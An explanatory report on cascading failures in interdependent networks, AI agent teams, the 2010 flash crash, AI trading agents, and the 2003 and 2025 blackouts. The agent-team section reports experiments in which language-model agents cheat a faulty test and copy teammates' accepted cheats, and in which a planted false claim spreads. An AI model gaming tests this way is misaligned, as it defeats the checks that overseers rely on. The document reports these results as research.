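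A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as its nodes average more than one link. Buldyrev and colleagues found that an interdependent pair needs an average of about 2.45. Their equations also show that the pair collapses suddenly. If its nodes average four links, an initial loss of 35% of them eventually leaves about 46% working, but an initial loss of 40% leaves none. A single network with the same average would still have 53% of its nodes in the main cluster after a 40% loss.

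The collapse can look as if it is about to stop. After the 40% loss, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. It then loses only one or two percentage points per stage for several stages, before dropping to 18%, 11% and zero.

In a single network, the main cluster shrinks smoothly towards nothing as the initial damage increases. When two networks depend on each other, it collapses suddenly because losses in each network cause further losses in the other. In the four-link pair, the process either stops with at least about 31% of the nodes still working or continues until they all fail. Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random faults, but they help less in a dependent pair because a hub may depend on a partner with very few links.

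### How many links are best?

Buldyrev's model includes the harms of dependence but none of the benefits. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model in which two networks can also benefit each other. Grains of load fall on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. On average each toppling causes exactly one more, so r is 1, and cascades range from tiny to enormous.

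In simulations of two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node had three links inside its own network, and some nodes also had a link to the other network. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by about 70%. Beyond that point, the chance rose again.

A few links help because the neighbouring network can absorb extra load. At 7.5%, each toppling causes an average of 0.98 further topplings in its own network and 0.02 in the other. With too many links, load returns more easily, and cascades that start in the neighbouring network spread into the first.

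A change that protects one network may harm the pair. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, mainly because each new link added capacity and therefore more load that could topple. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead, the largest cascades did not grow significantly. The best share of nodes to link across can also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best with about 5% of nodes linked across and the second with about 30%. Their earlier paper, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), recommends adding links to protect one network but removing them to prevent cascades that are large in both.

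The 7.5% is not a design target for real networks, because it comes from a model based on sand. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that sand does not obey the laws of electricity, and it does not behave like radar tracks either.

### Do real grids behave like the models?

In the models of Watts and Brummitt, failures spread from a node to its neighbours. But when a power line fails, its current shifts to parallel paths, and the next line to overload may be far away. Hines and colleagues show that the sequence of failures in the western US blackout of July 2, 1996, jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points.

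A map of the connections is therefore a poor guide to how bad a blackout will be. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack removed up to ten nodes at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They compared the loss of connections to generators with the size of the blackout in a simulation that approximated the flow of power. The correlation was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut connections by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. The blackouts were simulated, so the study compared a crude model with a better one rather than with real blackouts.

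Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the interdependence models in a similar way. They connected a model of the Polish grid to a communication network that carried measurements to a control centre and commands back, then made 5% of the nodes fail at random. They tried three versions:

- The communication nodes had reliable batteries and kept working during a blackout.
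- The communication nodes could fail when the local power did.
- The loss of a communication node also immediately shut down the generators and customers' supply at the matching grid node.

In the first two versions, more connections made the grid more robust, because the control centre could reduce supply or demand before overloaded lines failed. In the third, they made it less robust, as in Buldyrev's model. Korkali and colleagues found that either no coupling or full coupling always did best, whereas Brummitt found that an intermediate number of links was best.

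This is the most useful of these results for networks under automated control, because it shows that a link can stop a cascade by bringing information and commands, but can also start one if a node can't work without it. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) likewise found that a control policy could limit cascades between the two networks, but only if it took the flow of power into account.

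The controller in Korkali's simulations was an ordinary optimisation program, not a learned model, and it calculated the best available action from correct measurements. An AI controller that misjudged the state of the grid would send wrong commands through the same helpful links, but the simulations did not cover that case.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun testing cascade models on teams of language-model agents that read one another's work. These agents handle text and code rather than launchers or power lines. Unlike the nodes in the older models, they can change their output in response to another agent's arguments.

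Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. In their model, β is the chance that a message containing the claim persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. A third quantity, ρ, measures how well connected the team is, and equals n − 1 when n agents all read each other. The claim spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ.

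For teams in which agents shared messages freely, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With those values, even five agents who all read each other would have a βρ of 1.48, about 60 times δ. The agents were far better at passing on the claim than at correcting it. The close fit only modestly supports the model, because Xie and colleagues chose both values to match the curves. The criterion also fails for one-way chains. No message comes back in such a chain, so ρ is zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

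*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) asks whether a given number of agents can be connected in a way that makes the team reliable in normal use and also lets errors die out.

Xie's model assumes that each message has a separate chance of persuading its reader, as in an epidemic. An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) lets us check that assumption. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The last column below shows how many agents would have cheated after seeing three cheats if each cheat had influenced them independently and as strongly as the first.

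| Model | No cheat in view | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The second and third cheats had much less additional effect on Terra than an epidemic model predicts. The results look more like Watts's model with varied thresholds, in which many agents follow the first example they see and some don't follow even after several.

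Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running Luna, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Here the fault spread from neighbour to neighbour, unlike in a power grid. But it did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

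The choice of model mattered as much as the connections between agents. In Vaid's team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A network of such agents might have an r close to zero, even with the same connections that let cheating spread among copies of Luna.

If the agents matter this much, designers need to measure them before connecting them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without an inserted error and measured how much each agent's output changed. To predict how strongly the error would affect the final answer, they combined these responses along the path that messages took. Across six kinds of workflow and three models, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left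 out the individual agents. Giving retrieved documents to the agent that the method identified as a weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over using no retrieval. The method's scores measure how much an inserted error changes the answer, not how likely the system is to fail. The tasks were also limited to question answering, where a person can read the answer before it has any effect.

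## How can automated trading turn one order into a market-wide crash?

In an electronic market, a program's decisions take effect before anyone can read them. The sensors are price and volume feeds, the decision nodes are trading programs, and the effectors are the buy and sell orders they send. Every trade changes the prices and volumes that other programs read next, so a market has many feedback loops even on a quiet day.

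The best-documented failure of such a network is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported a $1 trillion loss in market value, most of which was recovered within the hour. The program that regulators blamed for starting the crash followed a simple fixed rule, without machine learning, but the crash is still relevant to AI because of how the trading programs interacted.

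### The crash of May 6, 2010

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and released their findings in September 2010. The findings, listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, describe a market already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares.

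The company used a program that sold the contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. It could have sold them as a single block or had a person manage the sale. When the same company had sold on this scale before, it had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

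The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. A contract sold ten times counts as ten trades, even if none of the buyers keeps it.

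*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified a feedback loop in the regulators' findings. The fund's selling raised the trading volume. Its program was set to sell a fixed share of that volume, so it sold faster, which raised the volume again. Much of the volume that afternoon came from firms trying to get rid of what they had just bought, although high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

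The branching model shows how strong such a loop can be. Suppose each contract that the program sells leads to m trades within a minute, counting the first sale. The program sells another 0.09m contracts in the next minute, so 0.09m corresponds to r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If m is 5, r is 0.45 and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would without the loop, since 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8. If m is more than about 11, r exceeds 1, and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops it.

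Arbitrage carried the fall from futures into shares. Arbitrageurs profit when two versions of the same thing have different prices, so they bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, or sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. On most days this link helps because one market can absorb some of the selling in another. But on May 6 buyers were becoming scarce in both. By 2:45:28 the E-mini market had buy orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. Buy orders for SPY had fallen to about a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

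Safety checks inside trading firms then made the crash worse. Many firms had set their systems to pause after an extreme price move, which can be a sign of bad data. Pausing is sensible for any one firm, but the same move reached all of them at once, and many stopped buying together. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had meant to honour, some as low as a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

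So the crash involved all three ways that one fault can cause many. The sell program and the high-frequency traders formed a feedback loop, arbitrage spread the fall from one market to another in a cascade, and the firms' pauses in trading were a common-cause failure.

### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, designed it to pause trading when the next few orders would move the price too far. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. Trading then restarted with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini had recovered nearly all of its loss.

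Trading stopped for five seconds, a long time for a trading program, though very short for a person. During that time the sell program had no new volume to follow, and buyers had a moment to return.

FOW reports that the sell program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, so it sold more than half of the 75,000 afterwards. Those later sales followed the same rule without causing a second crash, so the rule was dangerous only when few buyers were left.

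The halt covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 because they had no equivalent pause, a gap that later rules addressed.

### Who caused it?

Many people in the markets thought the regulators had put too much weight on one order. CME called the sale an ordinary hedge and pointed out that it was a small part of the day's trading and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program had never used orders that execute immediately, but a later study of the program's trades by the finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its sell orders did execute immediately. According to the traders' website NexusFi, Nanex also dated the real start of the crash to 2:42:44. Nanex said that one or more high-frequency firms then reached the most they were willing to hold and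 abruptly sold.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every completed E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with codes identifying more than 15,000 trading accounts. This was much better data than most others in this debate had. They classified accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, and labelled the 16 most active middlemen "High Frequency Traders". These 16 accounts made about a third of all trades by volume on those three days.

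The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, far more than the middlemen could hold. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the halt, according to FOW, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought only 50,000. The remaining 30,000 were several times what the middlemen would hold. This resembles the load-sharing model, in which a group of nodes looks healthy until the load exceeds its total capacity. Most of the surplus went to other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, who could take it only by selling shares elsewhere.

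Kirilenko and colleagues also found little sign that the high-frequency traders behaved differently during the fall. Their programs bought and sold in response to price changes much as they had on the previous three days. Shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices dropped further, but they always got rid of unwanted contracts. The slower market makers did change their behaviour. An engineer watching the fast programs on an ordinary day would have seen the same behaviour as in the crash, and would have had no reason to call it a fault.

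It is harder to say whether that behaviour made the crash worse. A 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The final article describes how holdings and prices moved together but draws no causal conclusion, because each affects the other.

Their data had an important gap because they covered only completed trades, not orders that traders placed and then cancelled. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with spoofing. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall, and that these orders had contributed to the flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to wire fraud and spoofing. Spoofing in effect feeds false readings to other traders' sensors,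 which could help explain why buyers were so scarce that afternoon. It would not explain the whole crash, because the fund was selling real contracts that somebody had to buy.

Most of this dispute is about what triggered the crash. The rival accounts agree much more closely that fast traders then could not hold what they had bought and that the fall spread through linked markets. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" and that links between markets had made things worse. That still seems right, and it means that banning one selling rule would have left the market open to a different trigger. Something similar did happen in the market for US government bonds on October 15, 2014.

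### What AI traders might change

In 2010 the trading programs came from many firms and followed many different rules, but AI traders could be much more alike. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents might amplify market swings if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. The danger is greater if the agents' goals have drifted from those their owners gave them. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models. Having a person approve everything an agent does would be the simplest way to loosen the coupling, but she said that this is probably unrealistic.

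Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, who spoke at the same conference, asked in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) how AI is changing finance and what supervisors should do about it. In an essay the next month, he called for closer oversight of AI-driven trading and for better information about which firms use AI, what they depend on, and whether synchronized strategies make different assets move together. The German report *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) describes the essay as a warning about herding and flash crashes.

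Theory gives some support to these warnings about what might happen. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI makes crises faster and more severe because the programs share data, act quickly, and gain from doing what the others do. If everyone else is about to sell, a program does better by selling first. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) likewise argues that the agents' effect on a market depends less on how intelligent each one is than on how varied and how closely connected they are.

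Simulations show that programs can also move together without copying each other or sharing a model. In a case the ECB described in a May 2026 research bulletin, simulated investors decide whether to leave their money in a fund using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Withdrawing always brings a small return, while staying in occasionally brings nothing. Each bad experience lowers the value the program puts on staying, and a program that has left can't learn that staying would have paid. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. When many such programs each learn alone, they end up withdrawing too much.

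The ECB bulletin distinguishes this herding from the collusion that Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and others have found in simulated markets, where trading programs settle on behaviour that raises all of their profits. In the ECB's case the programs act alike and are worse off for it, so a regulator who looked only for programs that profit from acting together would miss the herding.

### Has it happened yet?

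There is no well-documented case of AI agents causing a market crash. Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the harm as something that could plausibly happen.

*The February Wick* (2026), a blog post by the company BlockEden.xyz, attributes a three-second crash in a cryptocurrency market to 15,000 to 20,000 agents that ran versions of one strategy and all sold on the same news. This would be the kind of common-cause failure that Breeden fears. But a blog post by a company in the industry is not enough to establish that it happened. That would take trading records that identify which accounts belonged to agents and what they did, as the CFTC's records did for the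 E-mini.

Older, simpler trading programs have sold at the same time. In October 1987, investors had $60 to $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas for selling shares as prices fell, which added to the selling in that month's crash. In August 2007, several funds that traded by mathematical models held similar shares and had to sell them together. The general danger is therefore real, but how much AI adds to it remains uncertain.

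### A model of AI wealth agents

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tries to quantify this for AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Kohli simulates a further step, in which the agent also makes the trades.

The simulated market has 20 large US companies. Kohli builds its price movements from blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, so that calm and volatile periods look realistic. The agents manage 5% of the market in the standard version. When they sell more than they buy, prices drop in proportion to the square root of the imbalance, so an imbalance four times as large pushes prices down twice as far. The pressure fades over the following weeks.

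Each agent's assessment of the shares combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its provider's model, and a part that reflects its client. The agent also extrapolates recent price trends, because language models do this more than human forecasters.

Besides acting on these opinions, most agents follow automatic rules that protect their clients. Half of them cut their shareholdings when market volatility exceeds a set limit. Three in ten sell half of their shares once a client has lost 15%, and buy back after a partial recovery. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large price move, which leads to more trades when the market is unsettled.

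Kohli took the settings from published data where possible. The data include one provider's 80.5% share of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli used an earlier study of language models trading in a simulated market to estimate how far different models agree. The agents replace their holdings about once a year, not far from the 75% a year that researchers measured for American households.

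From these numbers Kohli calculates how many independent investors the agents amount to. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is

ρ̄ = (1 − h)[ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H].

Here h is the share of variation that comes from the individual client (0.4), ρₓ is the share of the models' variation that all models have in common (0.48), and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider (0.66). This gives a correlation of about 0.49. The opinions of N agents then vary as much, on average, as those of

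N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ̄]

independent investors. For ten agents that is 1.8. For a million it is 2.0, and it can never go higher, because adding clients doesn't remove what the models have in common. Kohli calls this limit the "monoculture floor". Even if every client had a different provider, the figure would rise only to 3.5, since the models would still partly agree.

In Kohli's simulations, having so few independent opinions does not make the market prone to crashes. When the agents manage 5% of the market, they cause a five-day fall of more than about 1.4% only 1% of the time, and that threshold does not increase when one provider dominates. Most of the agents' opinions are about which shares are better than others, so an agent that changes its mind sells one share and buys another. A million agents with the same opinion can therefore crowd into the same few companies without selling the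 market as a whole.

Market-wide selling comes mainly from the protective rules and clients reacting to big moves. To isolate the effect of speed, Kohli compared the AI agents with an older type of automated adviser that had the same opinions but checked each client once a month, on different days. The AI agents' worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. These ratios are rough because each comparison used only three runs. When the agents manage 5% of the market, for example, the ratio is 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

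This mechanism differs from the one in 2010. The agents in the model sell together mostly because they all see the same rise in volatility and apply the same limit to it, which makes this a common-cause failure, like that of the F-22s at the date line. The agents also respond to price falls that they have caused, but this feedback is weak. Even in a version of the model built to strengthen it, where every agent follows the protective rules and prices respond in direct proportion to selling, each 1% fall leads to a further fall of only about 0.06%.

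The concentration of clients with one provider does matter when that provider's model goes wrong. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. Prices fell by about 1.05% when the provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. If the same false news reached every provider, having ten made no difference.

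Kohli also replayed real crises with the agents added. Agents making up 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of nearly 40%, by about 8.6 percentage points. But in 2008 they would have slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early in that long decline and were buying again before it ended. So in this model, the agents make fast crashes worse.

### What reduced the selling?

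Kohli tested several changes on identical simulated markets. The table shows how each altered the worst falls that the agents caused.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No effect (±5%) |
| Opinions that depend more on the client | +6% (±3%) |
| Large random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% (±4%) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6%) |
| A cap on the agents' total daily trading, triggered by heavy flow | −35% (±4%) |
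| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% (±6%) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4%) |

Making the opinions more varied did not help, and adding random noise was the worst option. It caused a lot of needless trading, which cost clients the equivalent of up to 2.3 percentage points of return a year. The changes that worked all altered when and how the agents traded, and together they had no measurable cost for clients. The cap took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when Kohli combined it with the other two changes.

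The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. Where every agent had a volatility limit, varying the limits cut the worst falls by 65%, and slower trading cut them by only 19%. Where every agent sold after a loss, slower trading cut them by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse. The results seem to differ because all the agents still see the same rise in volatility when trading is slower, while clients with different portfolios reach their loss limits on different days even when the rules are the same.

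Regulators would also need a measure that helps predict market-wide selling. In 240 simulated markets with widely varying settings, an index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide selling. The share of clients at each provider was useless for predicting it. Firms could supply the combined trading figure without revealing any client's trades.

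These results all come from simulation, and some depend heavily on how Kohli built the model. Its agents follow equations rather than running on language models, and their opinions normally shift their portfolios only a little. Real agents that read the same alarming headline might advise every client to sell everything, and the false-news test suggests that the number of providers would then matter a good deal. The model also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' selling and either sell ahead of it or buy at the lower prices.

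The model's shortest step is one trading day. The 2010 crash, including the recovery of most prices, fits within a single step, so the model cannot show whether faster AI agents would make such a crash more likely. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to find out which features of AI agents make them herd.

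## How do power grids cascade, and what do automated loads change?

In the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. A power grid can't pause like this, because customers keep using electricity while engineers work out what went wrong. Grid failures are unusually well documented, since instruments time many of them to a fraction of a second and public bodies investigate the large ones. In the best-documented cases, the automation was mostly simple devices with fixed settings, not AI. AI is more prominent in a newer problem, which is that huge data centres can all disconnect from the grid at once.

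### How a grid reacts to a failure

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency, nominally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, shows whether they match. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If a large group of customers suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

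When a line fails, current redistributes at once across the remaining paths according to how easily each one conducts, without anyone directing it. Under the rule operators call N-1, a grid must be able to survive the loss of any single component. After each loss, operators need time to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

Devices called protective relays act much faster than grid operators. A relay measures the current and voltage at its own end of a line and opens a switch within a fraction of a second if the readings look like a short circuit. This prevents the equipment from burning out, but the relay has no information about the rest of the grid.

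One common type of protective relay divides voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. Suppose such a relay disconnects its line when the result falls below 100 ohms. Normally the line carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, which gives 200 ohms. If other lines fail, the current may double to 2,000 amperes while the voltage sags to 180,000 volts. The result is then 90 ohms, so the relay disconnects a line that has no short circuit and is carrying power for the lines that failed.

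### Ohio, August 14, 2003

This kind of misreading helped turn a local problem in Ohio into the largest blackout in North American history. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. FirstEnergy and MISO, the regional organisation that was supposed to oversee it, both lost important software that afternoon.

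MISO's problem was its state estimator, a program that combines many measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. Other software uses that picture to work out what would happen if another part failed. Shortly after noon, the estimator gave poor results because it lacked information about a line outage in Indiana. An analyst turned off its automatic runs, fixed the problem and forgot to turn them back on. Staff noticed the mistake at about 2:40 p.m., but the estimator then couldn't find a solution because it lacked information about a different outage. It wasn't working properly again until 4:04 p.m.

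At 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled. The control room's screens stayed on, but no alarms appeared, so the operators assumed nothing was wrong. The main server running the program failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff restarted the servers but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked.

Three major power lines then failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, so none was overloaded. Power lines sag as they heat up, and these touched trees that the company had let grow too tall. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines, including smaller ones that began to fail at 3:39. Neighbouring utilities and MISO telephoned to report signs of trouble, but without alarms the operators were slow to believe them.

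At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, one of the last strong links into the area. The relay tripped because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a distant short circuit, not because the line had touched a tree.

The failure now spread too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. Power surged around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, to reach Michigan and northern Ohio from the other side. Relays responded to the surges as if they were faults and opened more lines. The grid split into pieces, many of which generated too little power for their customers. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

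The slow phase lasted almost two hours, counting from the loss of the alarms, and the fast phase about seven minutes. According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. That is about 2% of the demand that the blackout eventually cut off. But operators would have had to black out many of their own customers on purpose, and for most of the afternoon they didn't know they had an emergency.

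Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, the power that holds up voltage. The software failures mattered because they left people unaware of these ordinary, preventable faults while there was still time to act.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Overloaded lines and low voltage spread the 2003 blackout, but in Spain's 2025 blackout the lines were lightly loaded and the voltage was too high.

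At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, an industry publication. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

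Reactive power is the energy that flows back and forth as alternating current builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields in the equipment it passes through. Too little reactive power in an area lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little current and absorb it when they carry a lot. Grid operators therefore need generators and other equipment that can absorb the excess when lines are lightly loaded.

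ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), show the first significant voltage swings at about 10:30 on the morning of the blackout. Later the grid began to oscillate, with power and voltage swinging back and forth. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

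Several things that should have held the voltage down then failed to do so:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When they cut their output quickly, they also stopped absorbing reactive power.
- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and falling short cost them nothing.
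- Operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Spain also had very little margin between its normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. Its grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at the time of one of the early disconnections, though the disconnection itself may already have raised the voltage.

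At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected about 355 MW of generation near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. These three losses totaled about 2,000 MW, or 8% of Spain's demand. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Small solar installations, including household panels, also disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

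Both countries had automatic defence plans, which cut off customers in stages when the frequency falls. The plans worked as intended, but they could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers helped to restore the balance between supply and demand, but it also pushed the voltage higher by lightening the load on the lines and removing equipment that absorbs reactive power. The panel recommends updating the plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

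Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that a series of circumstances far exceeded what N-1 requires a grid to survive. That is true of the final seconds, when several plants disconnected almost together, but this description suits the company because it draws attention away from the two hours before. The panel also found no single cause, but the factors it listed include the hand-operated reactors and the narrow voltage margin. It did not assign legal responsibility.

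The two blackouts had warning periods of similar length, but the second left far less time once the failures began to multiply.

| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow phase** | Nearly two hours after the alarms failed | About two hours after the first large voltage swings |
| **Fast phase** | About seven minutes | Under half a minute from the first large loss to separation from France |
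| **What drove the spread** | Current shifting onto overloaded lines | Voltage rising as generators left |
| **Effect of cutting off customers** | Could have prevented it, if done early | Could not stop it, and tended to raise the voltage |

### Data centres that leave together

In both blackouts, most of the equipment that disconnected was part of the power system. Large customers can now cause similar trouble. A data centre has batteries and generators to protect its computers, and automatic controls that switch to them. When these controls detect a disturbance, they can disconnect the site from the grid within milliseconds.

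On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability rules, investigated and published its findings in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Relays correctly cut the line off, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second.

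Data centres switched themselves to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them.

Most of them did so because of a counting rule. If a site's controls detected a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, they moved the site to backup power and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025) summed up the rule in a NERC presentation as "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

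This rule makes sense for one data centre, because three dips in a minute may mean a longer outage is coming, and batteries can only bridge a short gap. But many sites had the same rule and all of them experienced the same dips, so the mass disconnection was a common-cause failure, as when trading firms all paused after the same price fall in 2010. It also depended on two automatic systems whose designers had apparently not considered the other system. If the line's equipment had left more than 30 seconds between all its attempts, no site would have counted three dips in a minute. NERC now tells utilities to take such loads into account when they set the timing.

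The grid coped well in 2024. The frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and returned to normal in about four minutes, while operators disconnected equipment that was holding the voltage up. But engineers had traditionally planned for suddenly losing large generators, not this much demand.

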